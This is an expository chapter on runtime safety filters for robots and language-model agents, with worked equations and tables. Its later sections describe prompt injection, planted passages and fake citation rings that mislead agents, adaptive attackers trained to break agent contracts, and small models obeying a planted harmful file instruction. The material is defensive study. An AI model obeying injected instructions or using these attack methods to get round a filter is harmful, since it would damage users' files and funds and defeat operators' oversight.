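Even a policy trained against strong adversaries can meet conditions it handles badly, as the Go programs did. Designers of robots and vehicles therefore often add a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. A filter has three parts. The monitor estimates whether the agent could still stay inside its envelope after the action. The fallback is a second policy designed only to keep the agent there. The intervention rule allows the proposed action, changes it slightly or replaces it with the fallback's action.

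The policy under supervision, usually called the task policy, can be a neural network, a conventional planner or a person with a joystick. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) used one filter on a four-legged robot with several walking controllers and with human drivers, one of whom tried to steer the robot into obstacles. Filters for agents that run on language models work similarly, but check tool calls instead of motor commands.

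### The safety game

The monitor needs to know whether the agent is in its safe set. Engineers find this set by solving a game between the agent's controls and the disturbances. The solution is a *value function* V, which satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

Here x is the state, g(x) is the margin from earlier sections, u is the agent's action, d is the disturbance, and f(x,u,d) is the state one step later. V(x) is the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it and the adversary both play optimally. It equals the current margin or the smallest later margin, whichever is lower. The agent chooses its action first and the adversary then chooses the disturbance in response, which is the cautious order of play.

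If V(x) is zero or more, then g(x) is too, so the agent is inside its envelope now. Some action will also keep V at zero or more, whatever disturbance the adversary picks. The same reasoning applies at every later state, so the agent can stay inside indefinitely. If V(x) is negative, the adversary can eventually force the agent out.

The car from the section on envelopes shows how the calculation works. It is 30 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, and the adversary can set the braking rate anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s². The agent's best action is to brake fully, and the adversary's best reply is to set the rate to 5 m/s². The calculation assumes the car can continue past the obstacle, so the size of a negative value is the extra distance it needed to stop.

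| Seconds the calculation looks ahead | Smallest margin found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m |
| 1 | 12.5 m |
| 2 | 0 m |
| 3 | −7.5 m |
| 4 or more | −10 m |

For this car, V is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/10, where v is the speed. It is zero exactly at the edge of the safe set.

A computer can find V by starting with V equal to g everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. Each application extends the look-ahead by one step. The starting point matters because the equation also has useless solutions, such as any constant lower than every margin. Many programs add a discount factor, which leaves only one solution.

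Lin and colleagues modeled the robot as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, and used a grid of 600,000 points for each of their training environments. A grid for a state of 36 numbers would need 10³⁶ points even with only ten values for each number, so designers of more detailed filters train neural networks to approximate V.

### Braking early instead of hard

The simplest intervention rule passes an action if V would still be at least zero after the worst disturbance, and otherwise hands control to the fallback. Under this rule, the car may approach the obstacle at a steady 20 m/s until it is 40 m away, when it must brake fully, which is safe but uncomfortable. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) shows in a simulation that a filter of this kind can also switch rapidly back and forth at the threshold.

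*Robust control barrier functions* smooth the intervention. An earlier section used barrier functions to design tests, but here they limit the agent's own actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, define one as a function h that is negative in every failure state and satisfies

$$\max_u\,\min_d\,h\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ \geq\ \beta\big(h(x)\big)\quad\text{wherever } h(x)\geq 0$$

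The function β is zero when h is zero and increases with h. If β(h) is 0.9h, for example, the agent may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. Among the actions that meet this limit under the worst disturbance, the filter then picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal.

With ten steps a second and h equal to V, the filter requires roughly this much braking when the car is travelling at 20 m/s:

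| Distance to obstacle | V | Share of full braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0% |
| 50 m | 10 m | 50% |
| 45 m | 5 m | 75% |
| 40 m | 0 m | 100% |

The filter starts 20 m earlier than the switching rule and brakes gently at first, but it interferes when the car is still safe.

V works as h because it never decreases under the fallback within the safe set. Distance to the obstacle wouldn't work, because it can still be positive when the car is too close to stop. As long as β(h) is no larger than h, the fallback's action always meets the limit, so the filter always has at least one action to choose.

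### Playing out the game before acting

Nguyen and colleagues introduced *gameplay filters* in 2024. At every step, the filter simulates what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and then handed control to the fallback, while an adversary chose the disturbances. The real agent may take the action if the simulated one stays inside its envelope; otherwise, the fallback takes over at once.

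The simulation tests the fallback's actual behaviour, so the filter doesn't depend entirely on a stored estimate of V. But the simulation has to be long enough. For the car at 30 m, a two-second simulation would show no violation because it would end just as the car touched the obstacle, still moving at 10 m/s. Designers can avoid this by requiring every simulation to end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

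The adversary also has to be good at finding the worst disturbance. If it is a neural network that misses that disturbance, the agent will survive in simulation but might fail in operation. The simulator must run much faster than real time because it has to finish before the next action is due.

### Proved and learned filters

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter built on the exact value function keeps the agent safe against every disturbance within the assumed limits. A designer can rely on this proof if the model of the machine is correct, the agent starts in the safe set and the computed value function is accurate.

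For a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, no computer can solve the game exactly. Designers instead train three neural networks, using the alternating method from the previous section. A *critic* estimates V, the fallback learns to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary learns to lower it. In the method used by Oh and colleagues, the adversary updates faster than the fallback so that it keeps up with the fallback's changes.

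The proof no longer covers such a filter, because the critic may be wrong and the adversary may have missed the worst disturbance. Researchers can only measure how often it fails.

Statistics can partly fill the gap. Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict V from laser scans and compared its predictions with grid solutions at 10 million test points. They then looked for a correction large enough to cover nearly all the cases where the network overestimated safety.

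| Share of test cases the correction may miss | Correction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 m |
| 1% | 0.49 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m |

The filter is set to intervene when the network's estimate of V falls to 0.49 m instead of zero. The 1% is the share of states, drawn from randomly generated rooms with round obstacles, in which the network overestimates V by more than 0.49 m. It is not the chance of a crash. A building with long walls and narrow doorways could produce larger errors. The comparison also uses the simplified vehicle model, so it leaves out any difference between that model and a real legged robot.

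### Completing the task as well as avoiding failure

A filter that only prevents failure can stop the agent from doing its job. Oh and colleagues studied a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, that had to cross a 25 cm gap. The safest response is to stay on the near side, but if the filter rewards only arrival, the robot may jump and then fall over.

They solved two games in sequence. The first finds the *stay value* V_S, which is at least zero in the states on the far side from which the robot can remain there safely. The second finds the states from which it can reach one of those:

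$$V_R(x)=\min\Big\{g_R(x),\ \max\big\{V_S(x),\ \max_u\,\min_d\,V_R\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\big\}\Big\}$$

The inner maximum represents the robot's choice between settling where it is, which has value V_S, and carrying on. The margin g_R also counts a landing as a failure if the robot would fall or slide back from it.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each of three filters. The robot had a 36-dimensional state, and a trained adversary pushed its body with forces of up to 30 newtons, in any direction and at any point.

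| Aim of the filter | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoid failure and reach the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Avoid failure, reach it and stay there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The third filter made the task possible and was no less safe than the first. Its task policy only walked towards the far side, so the filter had to turn walking into a crouch, a jump and a landing, which is far more than an occasional correction.

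The learned filter lacks the guarantee of a proved one, and 13% of episodes failed. Errors in the networks may have caused these failures, or the adversary may have had forces that no jump could withstand. The study doesn't separate the two causes. Oh and colleagues also show the real robot making the jump and landing safely, but they give no success rate, and the adversary pushed the robot only in simulation.

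In 1,000 simulated races between model cars, the car using a filter that only avoided failure finished 98.2% of races without a collision but averaged one overtake per race. With a filter that also had to gain and keep the lead, the car finished 98.0% without a collision and averaged 9.6 overtakes. These races had no disturbances, so they test the filters' effect on performance but not their robustness.

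### Training the policy with its filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy performs better if it trains with its filter in place. Two Go2 robots faced each other on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tried to cross the other's line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Each robot's networks controlled its 12 leg joints, using 62 numbers that described both robots.

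The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the task policy with the filter switched on, so that training included all the filter's corrections, and used the same filter in the matches. They compared this with policies trained in other ways, both without a filter and with the same filter added after training. The table includes two of those methods, *early termination* and the *adaptive penalty*. Early termination ends a training episode when the robot breaks a safety rule. The adaptive penalty penalises violations more heavily until the robot meets a set limit. In the attack-and-defence version, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it.

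| Training method | Filter | Even game: won | Even game: safe | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination | Added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | Added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

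Each row covers 31,200 matches in each game. Adding a filter after training made both policies safer in the even game, but in attack and defence it lowered the early-termination policy's win rate by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupts them. Attaching a filter to a finished agent may therefore reduce its performance without improving its safety.

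The paper also proves that if neither robot can improve its play in a game with a perfect filter, neither can improve it in the original game by switching to another safe policy. This is because a perfect filter changes only unsafe actions, so every safe strategy is still available. The learned filter isn't perfect, since the robots still broke a safety rule in about 10% of even matches.

Wu and colleagues report that the strongest opponent in their pool had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against their policy, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other policies. But they did not train a new opponent to attack the finished policy, as researchers did to expose the Go programs' weaknesses.

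The robot also played ten trials in each role against a person. It scored in seven of its ten attacks, with two safety violations, and defended successfully in seven of its ten defences, with one violation. The early-termination robot succeeded in five attacks and six defences. Differences of one or two trials in ten are weak evidence by themselves, though they agree with the simulations. One of the other robots wandered across the field and never challenged the attacker, so it had no violations in its ten defences but lost all of them.

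### Short shocks and steady pressure

Most safety games limit the disturbance at each moment, so the adversary may push at full strength for the whole run. So and colleagues propose limiting the total effort instead, much like the budgets in an earlier section. Their value function, which they call LEAP, is the least effort an adversary needs to make the agent fail while the fallback is in control:

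$$J(x)=\inf_{d}\int_0^T \ell(d_t)\,dt$$

T is the moment of failure, and ℓ(d) is the rate at which disturbance d uses up effort.

A drone that flies back towards the centre of its corridor at 1 m/s shows the difference. If gusts can push it outwards at 2 m/s indefinitely, it drifts outwards by a metre every second, so no position is safe. If the designer lowers the assumed limit to 1 m/s, the calculation treats every position in the corridor as safe, but a sudden 2 m push can still force out a drone flying 1 m from the edge. If the limit is instead on total effort, measured in metres of push, the adversary uses the least effort by pushing the drone to the edge all at once, because the drone moves back towards the centre between pushes. J is then the distance to the edge. With a limit of 3 m, the filter hands control to the fallback whenever the drone is 3 m or less from the edge.

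So and colleagues prove that the adversary can't defeat the exact version of this filter without using its whole budget. Before any failure, J must fall below the threshold one last time. The fallback is in control from then on, and by definition the adversary needs at least the full budget to beat it. Gusts the drone has already recovered from therefore don't help the adversary.

The hardware test of LEAP used a Go2 robot that had to visit four waypoints. A small drone flew near the robot and turned towards it at random. During training, the filters had been exposed only to drones that flew straight at constant speed. The comparison included a filter trained without an adversary and a game-based filter trained against disturbances with a fixed limit at each moment. In the run that the paper illustrates, the drone turned into the robot's path. The robot collided with it when using the filter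 trained without an adversary, but avoided it when using LEAP. Over the whole test, LEAP had the best results for safety and progress, and the game-based filter came second.

All of these filters were learned, so the test compares ways of defining danger, not learned filters with proven ones. The two filters trained against an adversary did better than the others, which supports that kind of training. The case for a total budget is weaker because, in one of the paper's simulations, the disturbances exceeded the game-based filter's limit but stayed within LEAP's budget, so only LEAP's assumption held. A long, steady wind could reverse the result.

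The comparison in a simulated crowd is fairer, because the researchers tried several limits for the game-based filter. Low limits led to collisions, and high ones kept the robot from crossing. LEAP balanced avoiding collisions and getting across better than the filter did at any of those limits.

### Filters that predict from camera images

Some tasks have no convenient equations. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) had a robot arm slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Whether the egg slides or flips depends on friction, which the camera images don't show. The robot predicts the outcome with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses the images into a list of numbers and forecasts how those numbers will change.

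An adversary that could change the numbers freely would produce impossible events, such as an egg flying sideways off a level spatula. Seo and Bajcsy therefore require its forecast to stay within a Kullback–Leibler ball around the model's own forecast, and the resulting state to resemble states in the training data. They set both limits using recorded runs held out of training, so that the allowed changes would include nearly all those that really happened.

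The researchers changed the friction by covering the spatula with different tapes. They report that modelling the adversary cut the real robot's failure rate from 44% to 13%.

In a simulation, the robot had to slide one block onto another. The task policy failed in 54% of 2,000 runs without a filter, and a filter that used the world model's average forecast left the failure rate at 54%. That filter usually acted too late, and 82% of the runs in which it intervened ended in failure. When the filter used the adversary instead, failures fell to 19% and successes rose from 44% to 73%. When the researchers removed the check for realistic states, the robot never completed the task and still failed in 43% of runs, so the extra pessimism didn't make it safe.

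In another experiment, the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations with 20 settings for weight, friction and bounce. Only 10 demonstrations avoided failure in all 20 settings without a filter, compared with 77 with the adversarial filter. However, the share of runs that completed the task barely changed, from 33% to 34%. The filter mostly turned failures into timeouts.

### Monitoring around the filter

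A filter reacts to the next action. Designers also need slower checks on whether the filter's own assumptions still hold. Dai and colleagues propose that an agent should gain more freedom only when each kind of assurance has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person or team responsible for escalation. For a hypothetical delivery drone, the plan might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Response | Who may lift it |
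|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from the predicted path | 0.5 m/s for two seconds | Lower top speed and stay further from the corridor's edge | Software |
| Interventions by the filter | Five in a minute | Switch to a slow, conservative policy | Software, after informing the operator |
| Disagreement between position sensors | 3 m | Land at the nearest site | Operator |
| Request to leave the corridor | Any | Hover until a person authorises it | Operator |

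Frequent interventions are a warning even if each one succeeds, because the task policy may be facing conditions it never trained for. The threshold for returning to normal operation should be stricter than the one that triggered the response. Otherwise the drone could keep switching back and forth.

Human authorisation works only for slow decisions. The filter in the two-robot game ran 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per action. A person can approve a route or a large order in advance but can't approve individual leg movements.

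Lin and colleagues use prediction error to adjust the filter. Their program compares the robot's position after two seconds with where it would have been without any disturbance. If the robot is 0.6 m short of the prediction, the estimated disturbance is 0.3 m/s. The program collects these estimates over another two seconds, discards the extremes and sets the disturbance limit to the average plus two standard deviations. On slippery ground the limit rises, the safe set shrinks, and the robot keeps further from obstacles.

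This method suits steady problems such as a slippery floor but is poor at catching sudden ones. Lin and colleagues designed it to ignore brief noise. A slip of 0.3 m in a tenth of a second is a disturbance of 3 m/s while it lasts, but it appears in the estimate as only 0.15 m/s. The robot can also travel up to 4 m during a single two-second comparison.

### False alarms and late warnings

A more sensitive alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. A monitor that checks 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 per check would produce nearly two false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row removes most false alarms caused by random noise, but not those caused by a dirty lens, which affects every check. Waiting for repeated alarms also leaves less distance to stop in, as the half-second brake delay did in the earlier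 car example.

Seo and Bajcsy measured a similar trade-off with a simulated car whose true safe set they could calculate. The car moved at 1 m/s, and disturbances could push it at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. They varied the size of the Kullback–Leibler ball.

| Size of the adversary's set | Safe states flagged as unsafe | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
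| Calibrated radius | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |

Doubling the radius caught nearly all the dangerous states but also flagged most of the safe ones. The best radius depends on how harmful missed dangers and false alarms are. An operator might accept many false alarms from a warehouse cart that can stop and wait, but fewer from a car on a motorway, where an unnecessary stop is dangerous.

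### Where filters break

A filter can fail because its model of the machine is wrong. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², not the assumed minimum of 5, the switching filter still waits until the car is 40 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 9 m/s. Delays have a similar effect. In simulations by So and colleagues of six vehicles whose motors responded more slowly than in training, the game-based filter coped with moderate delays but became much less safe at longer ones. Lin and colleagues guard against modelling errors by treating them as disturbances, but they trained their network only on position disturbances of up to 1 m/s.

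The game also assumes that the agent knows its state. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 5 m, the car starts braking 35 m away and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s on the slippery road. Designers can add the largest expected sensor error to the required margin, but this doesn't protect against an obstacle the sensor misses completely or an attacker who falsifies readings, as in the humanoid robot experiments.

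An uncertainty set can account for some sensing errors. In one of Seo and Bajcsy's tests, the blocks had the same weight and friction in every run, but the cameras couldn't distinguish small differences in angle and position. The policy failed in 56% of runs with no filter, 39% with the filter without an adversary, and 18% with the filter with an adversary.

*Disturbances larger than the designers assumed* void the proof altogether, and setting a wider limit in advance shrinks the safe set.

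Finally, there may be *no safe fallback*. If a child steps into the road 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car is already outside its safe set and no filter can restore the guarantee. When no command can meet the safety limit, Lin and colleagues' filter relaxes the limit by the smallest amount possible, so the robot still has a sensible action to take, though not a safe one.

Stopping is a good fallback for a warehouse cart but not for a robot in the middle of a jump. Handing control to a person is another fallback, but it takes time. If a driver needs two seconds to take over at 20 m/s, the car travels 40 m before braking starts. If it needs another 40 m to stop, the handover has to begin at least 80 m from the obstacle.

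## Agents that run on language models

Agents built on large language models act by sending requests to other software. The model reads a task and chooses a *tool call*, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. A program carries out the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next call. Engineers can still search for such an agent's worst cases and put a filter in front of it, but they lose several things that the methods for robots relied on.

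### What changes when actions are tool calls

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses recordings of a robot's past movements to compute every place the robot could reach under a language model's plan. If any of those places overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan or switches to a safe one. The calculation assumes that a small change in the command has a limited effect on the movement, and that the robot can always stop within a fixed number of steps.

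Tool calls lack this regularity. A command that deletes the folder "logs" is only four characters shorter than one that deletes "logs/old", but it also removes everything else in "logs". Engineers have no equations of motion for a file system or an online shop, so they can't calculate how much the agent could change in the next second.

Attackers can also use text to manipulate an agent. The model receives its instructions and data in the same form, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. Designers could limit the gusts in earlier sections in metres per second and the pushes in newtons, but no comparable unit measures how much a paragraph can change an agent's behaviour.

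Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, point to two further differences. Some tool calls, such as wiring a payment or deleting a database, are irreversible. Operators also replace the underlying model within months, so a safety argument about one model soon goes out of date.

Harm can also build up from steps that look harmless. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe an agent that makes a normal transfer of $4,800, then sends the same amount to the same destination four more times. Together the transfers look like an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold, but each would pass an individual check. The envelope of such an agent therefore has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones.

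### Searching for small changes that cause failures

In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) adapt falsification to groups of language-model agents that work together. Their running example is a customer-support system that reads an email, looks up the customer's history, gets the parcel's location from a delivery service, drafts a reply and updates the ticket.

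Each run leaves a record of messages, tool calls and results. A program checks the record against *contracts*, which are rules that a record either satisfies or violates. One contract might require a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. Another might require the amount of unfinished work to fall at least once within a set number of steps. This second contract catches agents that keep passing a task back and forth.

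The adversary can reword the request, delay or corrupt a tool's response, reorder search results or insert notes into the agents' shared memory. The search looks for the cheapest set of changes that breaks a contract:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{cost}(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{at least one contract fails}$$

Here δ (delta) is a schedule of changes over the run. Its size depends on how many *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a model processes) change, how many faults the adversary switches on, and how much it alters the tools' responses. A fixed budget keeps the total small so the tests stay realistic.

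Suppose a tester assigns 1 point to each changed token and 20 to each forced timeout, and limits the adversary to 30 points. The adversary can change 30 tokens, or force one timeout and change 10 tokens, but it can't force two timeouts. If a single timeout makes the support system promise a refund without checking the order, the search reports a failure at 20 points. The tester chose the point values, though, and different values could change which failure takes the fewest points.

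This search is harder than the search for a damaging gust for two reasons. First, a contract gives only a pass or a fail, whereas the robustness score measured how close a flight came to failing. The framework partly compensates by also tracking the number of unfinished subtasks and the share of the agent's claims that have no supporting evidence. Second, a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Paduraru and colleagues store the random seed, the tools' responses and the injected faults so that engineers can replay a failure after changing the system. But exact replay requires control over the model's random choices, which a company that rents its model from another firm may not have.

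The paper defines the method and its measurements but reports no experiments, so it does not show whether the search finds failures faster than random changes would.

### Agents in misleading surroundings

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a simpler kind of test, in which the tools return false information. The adversary controls what the tools return but cannot see the agent's instructions or internal workings. In one set of experiments, agents judged factual claims using ten retrieved passages, some of which the researchers had planted. In another, agents followed references from one academic paper to the next, and the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in a ring.

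The main study covered more than 11,000 runs with five models from 2024. Without planted passages, the agents reached the wrong verdict on 7.9% of claims. This rose to 40.2% when one passage in ten was planted, 55.8% with three in ten, and 57.9% with five in ten. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads. These percentages exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

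The researchers then repeated part of the study with five newer models, using 100 scenarios for each kind of attack.

| Model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages planted | Runs that entered a ring of fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

On average, the newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts than the five older ones (42.5% against 58.4%) but entered rings more often (72.7% of runs against 59%). Zhan and colleagues describe the rate of entering rings as essentially unchanged, but that is true only without Llama 3, an older model that entered a ring in 5.6% of runs.

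There is good reason to leave out Llama 3, which looked up a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs. It entered a ring in 7 of those 8. An agent that doesn't use its tools can't fall into a trap, so the researchers recommend treating such a model as untested.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting false trails are separate abilities. In the main study, a statistical model trained on one kind of attack predicted the outcome of the other only slightly better than chance. The newer models support this conclusion less clearly, because the two that best resisted planted passages also entered the fewest rings. Qwen3.5 supports it best. It came third on one test and last on the other, so testers should run both.

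These results come only from fact-checking and citation tasks, so they can't predict how often an agent would send money to the wrong person. They also aren't worst cases, because the researchers varied the number and style of the false items but didn't search for the version that would fool a particular agent most often.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only how well it handles those attacks, and real attackers can revise their methods. Marín and Chaudhary describe attackers who watch an agent's responses, learn its limits and write inputs that stay just inside them. Retrained attackers beat each defence of the Go program KataGo. Attackers probably have even more room with text, because the rules of Go restrict every move, while an email can contain anything.

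Paduraru and colleagues describe how a tester could train an adaptive attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step the attacker receives a summary of the run and chooses the next change. The summary includes the type of action, the service the agent called and the contracts the agent passed or failed. The attacker earns reward for broken contracts, weighted by severity, and loses reward for costly changes and for failures that don't recur on replay. Such an attacker can plan attacks in stages, such as drawing an agent away from its assigned role and then exploiting the authority the agent still has.

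Developers could use this kind of attacker in the alternating loop from the section on training. As with the Go programs, a low success rate might only mean that the attacker is weak. Paduraru and colleagues also report that existing benchmarks show prompt injection is practical against agents that call outside services, and that defences remain incomplete. Designers therefore have reason to limit the damage an agent can do after a successful attack.

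### A filter that doesn't trust the model

Baheri and Wei treat the model as part of the adversary. The designer controls only which tool calls the filter permits in each situation. They assume that the model behind the filter always picks the permitted call most likely to end in harm, so a single bound covers confused, hijacked and deliberately hostile models.

The full transcript of a run can grow without limit, so engineers replace it with a short list of true-or-false facts. For an agent that manages files, these might be whether it is in a protected folder, whether it has permission to write, whether a person has confirmed the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Four such facts give 16 possible states. The agent's actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands the task to a person.

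The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the chosen call contain everything in the run's history that affects the next state.
2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that has reached an unsafe state stays there.
3. Halting is always possible and always safe.
4. The software responds in the same way whichever model issued the call.

The first assumption is the most demanding. Suppose the agent made a backup ten steps ago, so deleting a file is now harmless. If the list of facts doesn't mention backups, a run with the backup and a run without it can be in the same listed state but have different risks, so the assumption fails. The fourth assumption excludes websites that recognise an agent and treat it differently.

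Engineers must also list every state that each call could lead to, although they don't need to know the probabilities. The bound can be wrong if they miss a state, though unnecessary entries only loosen it.

### From logs to a worst case

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. Baheri and Wei call each combination of a state and a tool call a *row*, and they count how often each outcome followed it. They then draw a confidence set around those frequencies, with the radius

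$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{(2^{k}-2)\,R}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here n is the number of logged calls used for the row, k is the number of possible outcomes, and R is the number of rows. δ is now the accepted chance that at least one of the sets does not contain the true probabilities. The radius limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes in probability. Moving one percentage point from a safe outcome to a harmful one changes two probabilities by a point each, so the adversary can add at most half the radius to the risk.

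Suppose each call is either safe or harmful, there are 100 rows, the designer wants 95% confidence, and the logs contain 1,000 calls for each row. The logarithm is then ln(2 × 100 / 0.05) = ln(4,000), or about 8.29, and the radius is about 0.129. If 2% of the logged calls caused harm, the worst-case harm rate is 2% plus half the radius, or about 8.4%. The last column below shows the risk for a task in which the agent may make ten such calls.

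| Logged calls per row | Added margin | Worst-case risk per call | Worst-case risk over ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 points | 8.4% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 4.0% | 34% |
| 41,500 | 1.0 point | 3.0% | 26% |

If the true risk were 2% per call, the risk over ten calls would be 18%. Cutting the added margin to one percentage point takes about 41,500 calls per row, or more than four million across all 100 rows.

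Part of that margin comes from the formula, which ignores how rare the harmful outcome is. For 20 harmful results in 1,000 independent calls, an exact calculation at the same confidence level gives a worst case of about 4% instead of 8.4%. The general formula has the advantage that it also covers rows with many outcomes.

The logs also have a hidden bias, because an agent might stop using a tool after it fails, so the number of recorded calls depends on their outcomes. To avoid this, Baheri and Wei fix a number of calls, n, for each row before anyone looks at the data, and use only the first n. If a row has fewer than n calls, the adversary may choose any probabilities for the outcomes listed for that row. A call that nobody has logged therefore counts as certain to cause harm if harm is on the list.

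The computer then combines the rows by *robust value iteration*, a version of the calculation for robust Markov decision processes:

$$\bar V_j(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal D(s)}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{j-1}(s')$$

V̄ⱼ(s) is an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state from state s within j more calls. 𝒟(s) is the set of calls the filter permits in state s, and 𝒞(s,a) is the confidence set for call a. The value is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. The two maxima represent the adversary's choices of the worst permitted call and then the worst probabilities consistent with the logs. The computation starts at j = 0 and works up to j = T, the maximum number of calls the task permits.

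If the risk calculated for the starting state exceeds the designer's risk budget, the program forbids one call in one state and recalculates. It gives priority to calls whose removal would greatly reduce the risk and barely affect the task, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The program can always meet the budget because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk, though that filter would be useless. It doesn't guarantee the least restrictive filter that meets the budget.

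Baheri and Wei prove, with at least 95% confidence, that no model behind the finished filter causes harm with a probability above the computed bound. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the logs were misleading. The bound applies to each task, so a bound of 5% would permit about 50 harmful outcomes in 1,000 tasks. The operator can switch to a new model without recalculating anything, provided the tools, the permissions, the list of facts and the definition of harm stay the same.

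### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei first checked the bound on a grid whose true probabilities they knew. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 100 repeats with new sets of logs of the same size, the true risk never exceeded the bound. Because of this caution, the filter forbade about half of the available moves. It would have forbidden about a quarter if it could have used the discarded data.

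The next test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change. The logs came from 4,000 runs by a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that estimated risk directly from those logs assigned zero probability to any hazard absent from them. It therefore certified zero risk and blocked no actions, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time.

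Baheri and Wei's filter stopped the same adversary by forbidding about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call. A simpler rule, which forbade any combination seen fewer than ten times, also stopped it but forbade 77. The filter's certified risk rounded to zero, which suggests that it had blocked the listed routes to harm instead of making them unlikely. If so, the filter's safety in this test came more from the engineers' lists of possible outcomes than from the statistics.

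The researchers then placed seven controllers behind the filter without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 models, each at two levels of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a planted instruction to do something harmful. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth block in a row ended the episode. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models at the lower level of randomness.

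| Controller | Harm, no filter | Harm, with filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the filter in place, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. For any one controller, 150 episodes without harm are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%, at 95% confidence. Pooling all the episodes lowers the limit on the average rate to 0.29%.

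Without the filter, the planted instruction succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 attempts. The filter blocked the harmful call each time, and the model completed as many tasks with it as without it. The middle model improved with the filter because it had been skipping the confirmation step, and it went back and completed that step after a call was refused. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never finished a task, so the filter made it safe but did not help it finish any tasks.

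The models were small by 2026 standards, and every attack used the same instruction. The theorem also covers capable models and adaptive attackers, as long as they can act only by choosing tool calls, so neither limitation weakens it. An attacker who forges a confirmation or changes how the software responds could break the theorem's assumptions.

The first assumption is harder to defend. Baheri and Wei tested it by checking whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. They found no sign of such dependence in 160 rows of the grid or 15 rows of the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 rows failed, so the test can detect a serious omission. They stress that passing the test never proves that a list of facts is complete.

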